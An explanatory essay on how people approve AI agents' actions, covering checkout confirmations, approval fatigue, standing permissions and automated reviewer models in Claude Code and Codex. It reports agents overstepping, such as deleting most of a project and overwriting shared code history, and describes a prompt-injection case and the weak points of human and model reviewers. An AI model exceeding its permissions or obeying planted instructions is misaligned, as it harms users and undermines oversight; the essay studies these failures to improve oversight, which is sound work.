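2. It makes a shortlist of three and picks the cheapest, a non-refundable fare of 180 euros.
3. It picks the hotel beside the venue, at 570 euros for three nights.
4. It asks whether it may enter her phone and passport numbers on the airline's page, and she agrees.
5. It fills in both bookings and asks whether it may pay 180 euros to the airline and 570 euros to the hotel.

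She sees two reasonable prices that add up to 750 euros and clicks "yes". The agent has followed every rule, but she has just bought the ticket she would have objected to, because she may have to cancel when her father gets a date for his surgery.

Steps 1 to 3 decided what kind of trip she would get, but none of them required confirmation, because searching, shortlisting and choosing a fare have no effect on the world until somebody pays. The rules apply to actions, so they require confirmation of the payment but not of the fare choice that makes the payment hard to undo.

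When the agent finally asks her to confirm the purchase, she can refuse, but she hasn't compared the options. She wouldn't know that she should refuse unless she knew that a refundable fare exists for 340 euros and fits her limit if she stays across town. Refusing is also unattractive by then, because the agent has finished the work, the fare may go up, and a bare "no" doesn't tell the agent what to change.

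OpenAI's guidance makes this order of events likely, because it instructs agents to do as much of the task as possible before stopping ("Do not ask early"). Asking late interrupts the user less and lets her judge an exact price and recipient instead of a vague intention. But it also means that the agent has filled most of the gaps by the time it asks for confirmation.

The way the agent asks for confirmation can help a little. OpenAI lets an agent combine several steps in one confirmation if they are all imminent and well defined. If the agent had asked about the flight alone, the user would have paid for it before seeing the price of the hotel. With both amounts on one screen, she can at least see that she has 150 euros left, though not that the refundable fare costs 160 more. The agent also has to explain the risk of what it is about to do, and a careful one would mention that she can't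 get the 180 euros back. It could also mention the fare that came second. OpenAI's rules don't require that, but it would bring her closer to choosing between fares, instead of only being able to reject one.

Confirmation works much better for the note to her colleagues. The agent shows her the text and the recipients, she remembers that her boss should hear first, and she tells it to wait. She can decide from what is on the screen, because the choice she cares about is whether to send the message now.

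### Showing what a step would lead to

The checkout screen failed her because it described the payment but not its consequences. Researchers have tested a screen that describes consequences, for a related problem in which a harmless-looking step completes something the user has forbidden. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

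The researchers' screen quotes the user's original instruction, lists the exact file and recipient, and describes the combined effect in plain words, namely that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, and it links to the underlying events so the user can check the description. A separate program that records what the agent did supplies the information, so none of it comes from the agent's own account.

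Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the screen. Each person decided whether to approve each of 12 proposed steps, six of them harmless and six that broke the user's instruction.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden steps approved | Harmless steps approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the step | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
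| The exact details of the step as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the bare prompt, which resembles what many agents show, people approved more than half of the steps they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for that is weak. Adjusted for differences between tasks, the estimated reduction in forbidden approvals is 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log, but took twice as long as with the bare prompt.

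Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the forbidden steps. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either that screen or the log. Real use is probably harder, because half of the steps in the experiment were forbidden, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. A user who meets one bad request in a hundred is likely to look less closely. But the participants were judging someone else's instructions, and users may recognise a breach of their own wishes more quickly.

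The screen also depends on the recording program, which flagged 107 of 120 forbidden steps in a separate test. A reviewer would get no useful warning about a step that the program missed. When Hossain and colleagues let the program block steps without asking anybody, one small agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52. The agent also finished 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. It may therefore be better to have software enforce a rule such as "summary totals only" and leave the person to decide the cases that the software can't settle.

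This would help the Lisbon user less, because she only set a price limit, and the booking is within it. No program can check the fare against a worry she never mentioned. But she could do that herself if the screen described the effects of the purchase: "You will be home on Friday evening. If you cancel, you lose the 180 euros for the flight." The agent still has to choose which effects to show, because a full list would be as hard to read as a log.

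### Purchase mandates

A click on the agent's screen doesn't prove to a seller or bank what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements from the user that sellers and payment companies can verify. When Google announced the protocol in September 2025, it described two ways of approving a purchase. If the user is present, she signs a cart mandate, which fixes the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs an intent mandate, which lets it complete a purchase that meets conditions such as a price limit and a time window.

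A cart mandate is a signed confirmation at checkout. It protects the user if the basket or the price changes after she approves them, but she still sees the basket only after the agent has filled it.

With an intent mandate, she makes her decision before the search. This suits purchases she can't be available for, such as a fare that drops for an hour at night. OpenAI's guidance does not allow this for agents that operate a computer, since it requires confirmation at the moment of every payment. The result also depends much more on what she writes. If she signs a mandate for "a trip to Lisbon under 900 euros", the agent can buy the non-refundable ticket without stopping. If she adds that she must be able to cancel, she fills the gap that matters most to her before the agent chooses anything. A payment company can easily check a price limit, but it would have to rely on the airline's description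 to know whether a fare is refundable.

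## What repeated approval costs in time and attention

The Lisbon traveller answers a handful of confirmations, but a developer with a coding agent may answer dozens in an afternoon. The software around the agent raises a permission prompt, a request to allow one command or file change, whenever a step goes beyond what she has already allowed. Each prompt takes time to read and interrupts her other work, and the agent waits until she answers. She also tends to read less carefully as the prompts pile up, which is the most serious problem because the reason for asking is to have her read carefully.

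### Reading, interruption and waiting

Reading a single prompt is quick. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 who had to approve every one of its 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them in total, or about 8 seconds per action. That is probably close to a minimum, since the prompts were short and no real money was at stake. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed 33 seconds for the screen that spelled out consequences. At that rate, Yan's 18 prompts would have taken about ten minutes.

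The total time spent on approvals depends mostly on how often the agent asks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may work freely. Under manual approval, the agent would have stopped to ask about each of the other 720. At 8 seconds each, the user would have spent 96 minutes reading and clicking. The researchers call the numbers illustrative, and the share of actions that need approval depends on the task and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

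Those 96 minutes would be spread across many interruptions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, each of which makes the developer switch from her own work to the agent's and back. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that this defeats the point of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". None of these researchers measured how long people need to get back into their own work after a prompt, so the 96 minutes may leave out most of the time lost.

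An agent that needs approval has to wait if the developer is away. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers for *TraceLab*. The median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds. These waits include time spent reading the agent's work and deciding what to ask next, so an approval may come sooner. But it may take longer if the prompt appears in the middle of a long task, when the developer has stopped watching.

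Approvals do not seem to have delayed these developers much. For most Codex tool calls, Zhu and colleagues could subtract a command's running time from the time until its result came back. The remainder, which includes any wait for approval, had a median of 0.13 seconds and exceeded 10 seconds in about 1 percent of these calls. The developers may have allowed most commands in advance.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use auto mode, where a second model answers the approval prompts, complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). People who switch auto mode on may already have been heavier users, so not having to answer prompts probably explains only part of the difference.

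### Why users approve 97 percent of prompts

Approval fatigue means that people check approval requests less carefully as they answer more of them. Users were accepting 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the problem, and 97 percent by August 2026.

The problem is older than AI agents. Wang and colleagues note that people clicked through more than 90 percent of browser warnings about insecure connections without reading them. Earlier researchers also found that Android users paid little attention to permission requests and understood them poorly, and that people notice a security dialog less each time it appears. Privacy notices became a similar burden.

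Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, a higher share than for commands. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, but the difference could have other causes.

Most commands may be harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. According to OpenAI's figures, the second model that reviews requests in Codex approved 713 of the 720 in the snapshot, or 99 percent, and software doesn't get tired. A fully alert person might therefore approve almost everything too, so the 97 percent is weak evidence of carelessness.

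Another possibility is that people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt that Codex showed a user who had asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex asked her to approve a long line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word, and then searched the file for both the old word and the new one. A short command can be even harder to judge. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves everything in that script, but the prompt shows none of it.

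A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Developers who inspect diffs, which show the changed lines of code, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without careful review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

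Finally, plans are easier to judge and to dislike because they are mostly in ordinary language and concern the developer's own project, about which she has opinions. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in while an agent works, the common answers were complaints that could also apply to a plan: the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had requested (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky command.

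Rejecting a plan also takes little effort, because the user can ask for changes. Anthropic does not specify whether it counts such a request as a rejection. If it does, the 39 percent includes people like the gym's developer, who asked for Google sign-in instead of passwords. Many users also turned plan mode on because they wanted to review a plan, whereas permission prompts appear whether or not users want them.

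The approval rates can't separate these explanations. To do that, someone has to show people a command that is known to be dangerous.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewing model, which it calls the classifier.

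The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
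| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, whereas at their overall rate they would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, but the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been hard for people as well.

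Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline. The harmlessness of most commands can't explain it, because every planted command was dangerous. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

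About five in six testers approved the command even early in the session, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. Fatigue within the session can explain the fall from 17 percent to 5, but not most of the misses. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or they may not have understood the command.

Or they may not have cared, because they were not working on their own projects, had no files to lose, and had little reason to hold up a paid task by refusing a command. Developers may be more careful with their own code, but high stakes don't reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of seven kinds of action.

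Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment also can't show whether someone who had approved it would check the next prompt more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so some of the 143 refusals may have been luck. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default, though only a very large bias could account for the gap between 14 and 89 percent.

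In other experiments people caught much more:

| Experiment | Steps people should have refused | What the prompt showed | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest screen | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 6 of 12 | The facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | A description in plain words | 59.6% |

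The steps varied in seriousness because Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as overreach, even buying a 12-dollar travel insurance policy that some people might welcome. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The prompts in the Anthropic study were probably still harder to answer well. They showed commands, which are harder to understand than plain descriptions. The dangerous command was also a rare exception among ordinary ones, so the testers had less reason to be suspicious. This second point is a guess, because nobody deliberately varied how often dangerous actions appeared.

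### What developers report about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another often approved without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

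Most respondents (77 percent) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This may save attention, but it only works if the person notices that a request is dangerous before deciding how closely to read it. Anthropic's testers mostly either missed the danger or did not act on it.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had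 not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Wu and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may have moved their attention from the prompts to the agent's output, which 57 percent of the sample watch so that they can step in. Watching works well for catching a wrong approach that unfolds over minutes, but it can't stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

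Handling prompts may also be linked to accepting poor work. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding agreed slightly more often. The link is weak, and a survey can't establish which came first.

Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from her past approvals. If she clicked "yes" forty times because she was tired or had a deadline, those clicks show only that she wanted to get on with her work.

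### Standing permissions and settings that skip the prompts

Users can avoid many prompts by giving a standing permission, which approves a whole class of actions in advance. Prompts often include this option. In Zhong and colleagues' example of the replaced word, the user could approve the command and choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. She wanted to change one word in one file, but one extra keystroke would have let the agent change other files the same way without asking.

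Anthropic published figures on how many people use these ways out. As of June 2026:

| Way around the prompts in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance | 49.5% |
| Users who had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, or had used the setting that bypasses permissions | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with the bypass setting on | 25% |

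The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any command that starts an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. A Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger, so Anthropic considers the second kind of rule practically the same as the first. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Even if they cover only users with a rule, about a quarter of all active users had let the agent run nearly any shell command.

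Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python". One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off. Experience doesn't seem to make people more cautious. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom.

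Some of these choices end badly. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, a prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command (some reports involved both). One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. People rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the collection can't show how risky it is to skip the prompts, but it does include many cases in which a protection didn't help because the user had found it too tiresome to keep.

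More carefully chosen standing rules did not reliably save time in Yan's experiment. Before the simulated day began, one group of 35 people chose whether the agent should always be allowed to act, should ask, or should never act in each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but setting them took time, and the total of 129 seconds was not reliably shorter than the 142 seconds of the group that approved every action.

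The group with rules also blocked fewer of the overreaching actions, about 40 percent compared with 60 percent in the group without rules, mostly because its members said yes more often when the agent asked. The agent asked 56 times to do something that the participant had said beforehand it should never do, and participants approved 24 of those requests. Yan's experiment can't show why, but people may feel that they have dealt with a risk once they have set a rule for it, even if the rule only tells the agent to ask.

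"Never" would have been a better rule for private information, because none of the assigned tasks required the agent to read any. Still, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what the tasks would require. Anyone who sets rules for an agent in advance faces the same uncertainty.

### Fewer prompts may stop more harm

A prompt prevents harm only if the agent asks and the person then refuses. Suppose, in round numbers, that an agent asks before 90 percent of harmful steps and the person catches 14 percent of those she sees. The share stopped is

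0.90 × 0.14 = 0.126

or about 13 percent. If the agent never failed to ask, the share would rise only to 14 percent. If the person caught twice as many, it would rise to 25 percent.

The 14 percent comes from commands in a test environment, and people may do much better with a payment screen that shows a price and a recipient. At Yan's rate of 60 percent, the product would be 54 percent.

The two numbers also affect each other, since each prompt leaves the user with less attention for the next. If an agent asks before 90 percent of harmful steps, but so often that the user is always past her fiftieth prompt, she stops 4.5 percent of them at the testers' late rate of 5 percent. If another agent asks before only 60 percent, but rarely enough that she stays at the early rate of 17 percent, she stops about 10 percent. The 60 percent is invented, and the testers' decline may partly reflect differences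 between people, but an agent that asks less can end up safer if attention falls that quickly.

Agents can ask for approval less often if more of their steps are reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews one list of changed files at the end instead of a prompt for each command. The agent can also inspect what a command did and undo it. In 11 tasks where a command had hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed the user less.

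She can skim that list too, but it at least shows what happened to her files instead of a line of code. Undoing doesn't help once an agent has read a password or private key, so YoloFS still stops to ask before the agent opens sensitive files.

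## When software reviews the agent's steps in place of the user

People approve almost every permission prompt, so the makers of coding agents now let a second model answer the prompts. In this automated review, the model allows or blocks a step before the agent takes it, and the user usually doesn't see the request.

### What the reviewer checks

In auto mode, Claude Code's form of automated review, the agent can read files and edit anything in the project folder without a check. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and undo these edits later, because their tools keep earlier versions of the code. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the reviewer, unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them.

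The reviewer is a model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might sway the verdict, and the results of its commands, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it decides to block the step, it reviews the step again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and both stages together 0.4 percent.

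Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what the reviewer blocks by default, including changes to live systems, sending sensitive data elsewhere, and destroying files that existed before the session. The user can add a limit by stating it. If she tells the agent not to publish anything until she has looked at it, the reviewer blocks publishing until she lifts the limit. But Claude Code condenses long conversations, which can remove her message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule if she needs a guarantee.

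Codex has a similar feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent has the same limits as before, but a model reviews its requests to go beyond them instead of the user.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that need no review | Reading files, editing files in the project folder | Anything the sandbox already allows |
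| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls |
| What the agent does after a block | Looks for a safer way or asks the user | Looks for a safer way or asks the user |
| What happens after repeated blocks | After three in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user again | After three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn |
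| How the user can overrule a block | She approves the step herself | She allows one more try, which the reviewer checks again |

In Codex, the reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the security policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

When software reviews the agent's steps, the user hears from the agent far less often. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex actions, the reviewer blocked seven of 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

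### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers (AI News Hub, *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls*, 2026). OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to switch it on.

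That exception lasted about six weeks. According to the current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan, beginning with version 2.1.283. Aleinikov (2026) already described that version in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on 28 September. Users can switch back to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

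On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, extending automated review beyond coding. Anthropic's *Release notes* for those apps don't mention the change through 12 November, so it is unclear how far the rollout has got.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared automated review with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

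Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions under manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent under auto mode. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. That number could reverse the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode:

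| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Number of sessions with such harm | about 6 | about 7 |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but slightly more harm. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, comparing the published percentages would be fair, at least in this respect.

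The users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's steps themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People who follow that advice use manual approval where mistakes do the most damage, which would raise the manual figure even if they reviewed well. But auto mode sessions probably contain more work, and so more chances for something to go wrong, which makes their lower figure more impressive.

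The flagged sessions are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the experiment in which paid testers stopped far fewer planted commands than the reviewer did. OpenAI also found that, on computer tasks it selected to provoke misbehaviour, Auto-review cut harmful outcomes from 22.0 to 4.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4 to 1.8 percent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Automated review probably prevents serious harm better than the average user clicking through prompts does. But Anthropic acknowledged in March that for someone who really checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

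### A safe step and a chosen step

Automated review checks whether a step could do serious harm and whether the user's request covers it, but not whether this particular user would have chosen the step.

Suppose a reviewer like Claude Code's oversaw the Lisbon booking. It would very likely block a payment of 570 euros to a private account the user had never mentioned. It would allow the agent to pay the same sum to the hotel beside the venue, because the user asked for a trip, the hotel is genuine and the total is under 900 euros. But that hotel is wrong for her because it leaves too little money for the refundable fare.

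The reviewer lacks the information to detect this. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't receive the agent's search results, so it would have no record of the refundable fare. The Codex reviewer would have the search results, but no information about her father's surgery. Either could act on a limit she had stated, such as "nothing I can't cancel", but she would have to think of it first.

As written, Anthropic's instructions to the reviewer are stricter. Whatever the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. If the reviewer applied that rule to every step, it would block the hotel booking and nearly everything else that makes delegating a trip useful. In practice, the rule affects only steps that already look dangerous. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent finds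 the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The reviewer blocks this because the job might belong to someone else. The block protects the user's choice, but only because a wrong guess would destroy somebody's work.

Even for dangerous steps, the reviewer has trouble judging what the user agreed to. When Anthropic tested the March version on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the reviewer allowed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Inferring a preference the user hasn't expressed is much harder than judging what they agreed to.

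On the climbing gym's website, the default rules for automated review would probably block the agent from merging the 40 shared accounts in the live customer database, because that changes a live system. But the other open choices, the thirty-day session and the wording of the error messages, are edits in the project folder, so the reviewer would never receive them.

Harmless choices like these can together change the outcome. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had fifty professional analysts evaluate a policy using Claude Code. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent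 expected by chance. The coin flips for those four decisions, without the one for the final recommendation, correctly predicted whether analysts would recommend extending or ending the policy 82 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. A reviewer looking for harm would have had no reason to block any of these steps.

### Where the user's attention goes

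Automated review might still give users more say over such choices. People are bad at judging shell commands but reject plans fairly often, so removing routine prompts could leave them more attention for plans and questions. Claude Code still brings both to the user, and its question tool needs a person to answer it in every mode.

Some developers keep particular decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but checks every review of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so they show what a thoughtful user can do, but not what most users do.

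The prompts were tiresome, but they may also have given users their last chance to notice a choice while it was still easy to change. The gym's developer would have seen the thirty-day session on her screen if she had approved each edit. Vorwerck says Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. The Nuro engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes the next morning. By morning, an agent may have built a good deal on a choice it made in the first hour.

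Auto mode also reduces the clarifying questions that are supposed to get the user's spare attention. According to Anthropic's documentation, it "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", except where the user's instructions rely on them. Some users give up planning as well. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, describes dropping plan mode in June and moving all his work to auto mode. He writes that he chose this knowingly, whereas a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

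Users may instead spend the attention they save on running more agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees had begun building tools to monitor the agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this with an old finding from safety research, that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. Anthropic's employees use agents far more than most people do, but other companies may follow.

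How much users lose probably depends on what they were approving. They learn little about a website's design from a prompt to approve a shell command, so they lose few design choices without it. They did see design choices when they approved edits one by one, although many developers had probably stopped reading closely. Anthropic also found that people using Claude Code generally decide what to build and let the agent decide how, so the agent was already making many of these choices.

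Anthropic may have the data to test whether removing the prompts freed users' attention for planning. Between 14 August and late September, auto mode was the default on some subscriptions but not others. If users did have more attention for planning, those on the subscriptions that switched first should have changed or rejected more plans per session during those weeks than they had before. The count has to be per session, since the share of plans rejected could rise just because careless users had stopped asking for plans.

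An experiment could test directly whether people notice an agent's design choices. Researchers could ask developers how they prefer to handle ten design questions, such as session length, and then have the agent quietly go against one of those preferences. Half of the developers would approve each step themselves and half would have automated review, and both groups could ask for plans and run as many agents as they liked. If automated review frees attention, developers who have it should catch the unwanted choice more often, mostly in the plan. If approval prompts were the last point at which people noticed such choices, those developers should catch it later or not at all.

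## Whether an approved plan is the user's own plan

Suppose that most developers in such an experiment accepted the plan without noticing the unwanted choice. Whether their acceptance makes the plan theirs depends on its role in their own planning and on how much of the plan they decided. The studies of felt ownership measured whether a plan felt like the user's own, which is a separate question.

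### Plans that somebody else drafted

People often take over plans that others wrote. A traveller follows the itinerary her travel agent put together. A minister signs a brief that officials drafted, and people then treat the policy as the minister's. According to Bratman's theory of intention, a plan is a person's own because of how she uses it in later reasoning, whoever thought of it. On this view, a user adopts an agent's plan when she takes it into her own planning and lets it guide what she does next.

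Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues that people who act together must be able to act directly on one another's intentions, much as they act on their own. On holiday, for example, one partner might choose the early ferry and the other start packing without checking the timetable. A user who leaves for the airport because the agent booked the 2 p.m. flight does something similar, although philosophers disagree about whether a language model has intentions for her to act on.

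Adamo (2023), in a doctoral thesis on authority, concludes that following someone else's plan is compatible with autonomy. There is a tension, because a plan can guide a person only by settling matters she would otherwise weigh up for herself, but an authority's plans can also help people act on the reasons they have. *Self++* (2026), a design proposal, applies the idea to AI. The user delegates an outcome, the system proposes a plan, and the two revise it until she endorses it. According to the proposal, she remains the author of "goals and approvals".

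But a person can follow a plan without it being her own. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, describes Abel, who hires Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to repaint it. Both accept and follow Abel's plan, but neither is committed to getting the house painted, so if Charlie threatened to leave, Baker would have no reason to work out how to finish the job. The Lisbon user didn't draft her itinerary, but its aim is hers, and if the agent failed she would look for another way to achieve it.

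### Two users with the same itinerary

Marta and Helen are managers in the same situation as the Lisbon user. Each has a father waiting for surgery and has not mentioned him to the agent. Both receive the same itinerary: departure on Tuesday at 2 p.m., return on Friday evening, three nights beside the venue, and a total of 750 euros. Marta reads it and arranges her week around it. Helen looks at the total and clicks "accept". The three roles that Bratman and others assign to intentions show how much the two approvals differ.

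| What an intention does | Marta | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Raises questions about how to carry it out | Arranges a lift to the airport and someone to collect her daughter from school | Has not thought about either |
| Rules out options that conflict with it | Turns down a meeting on Tuesday afternoon | Agrees to the meeting |
| Makes her track progress and adjust | Sees that the airline has moved the flight, and changes the lift | Finds out at the airport |

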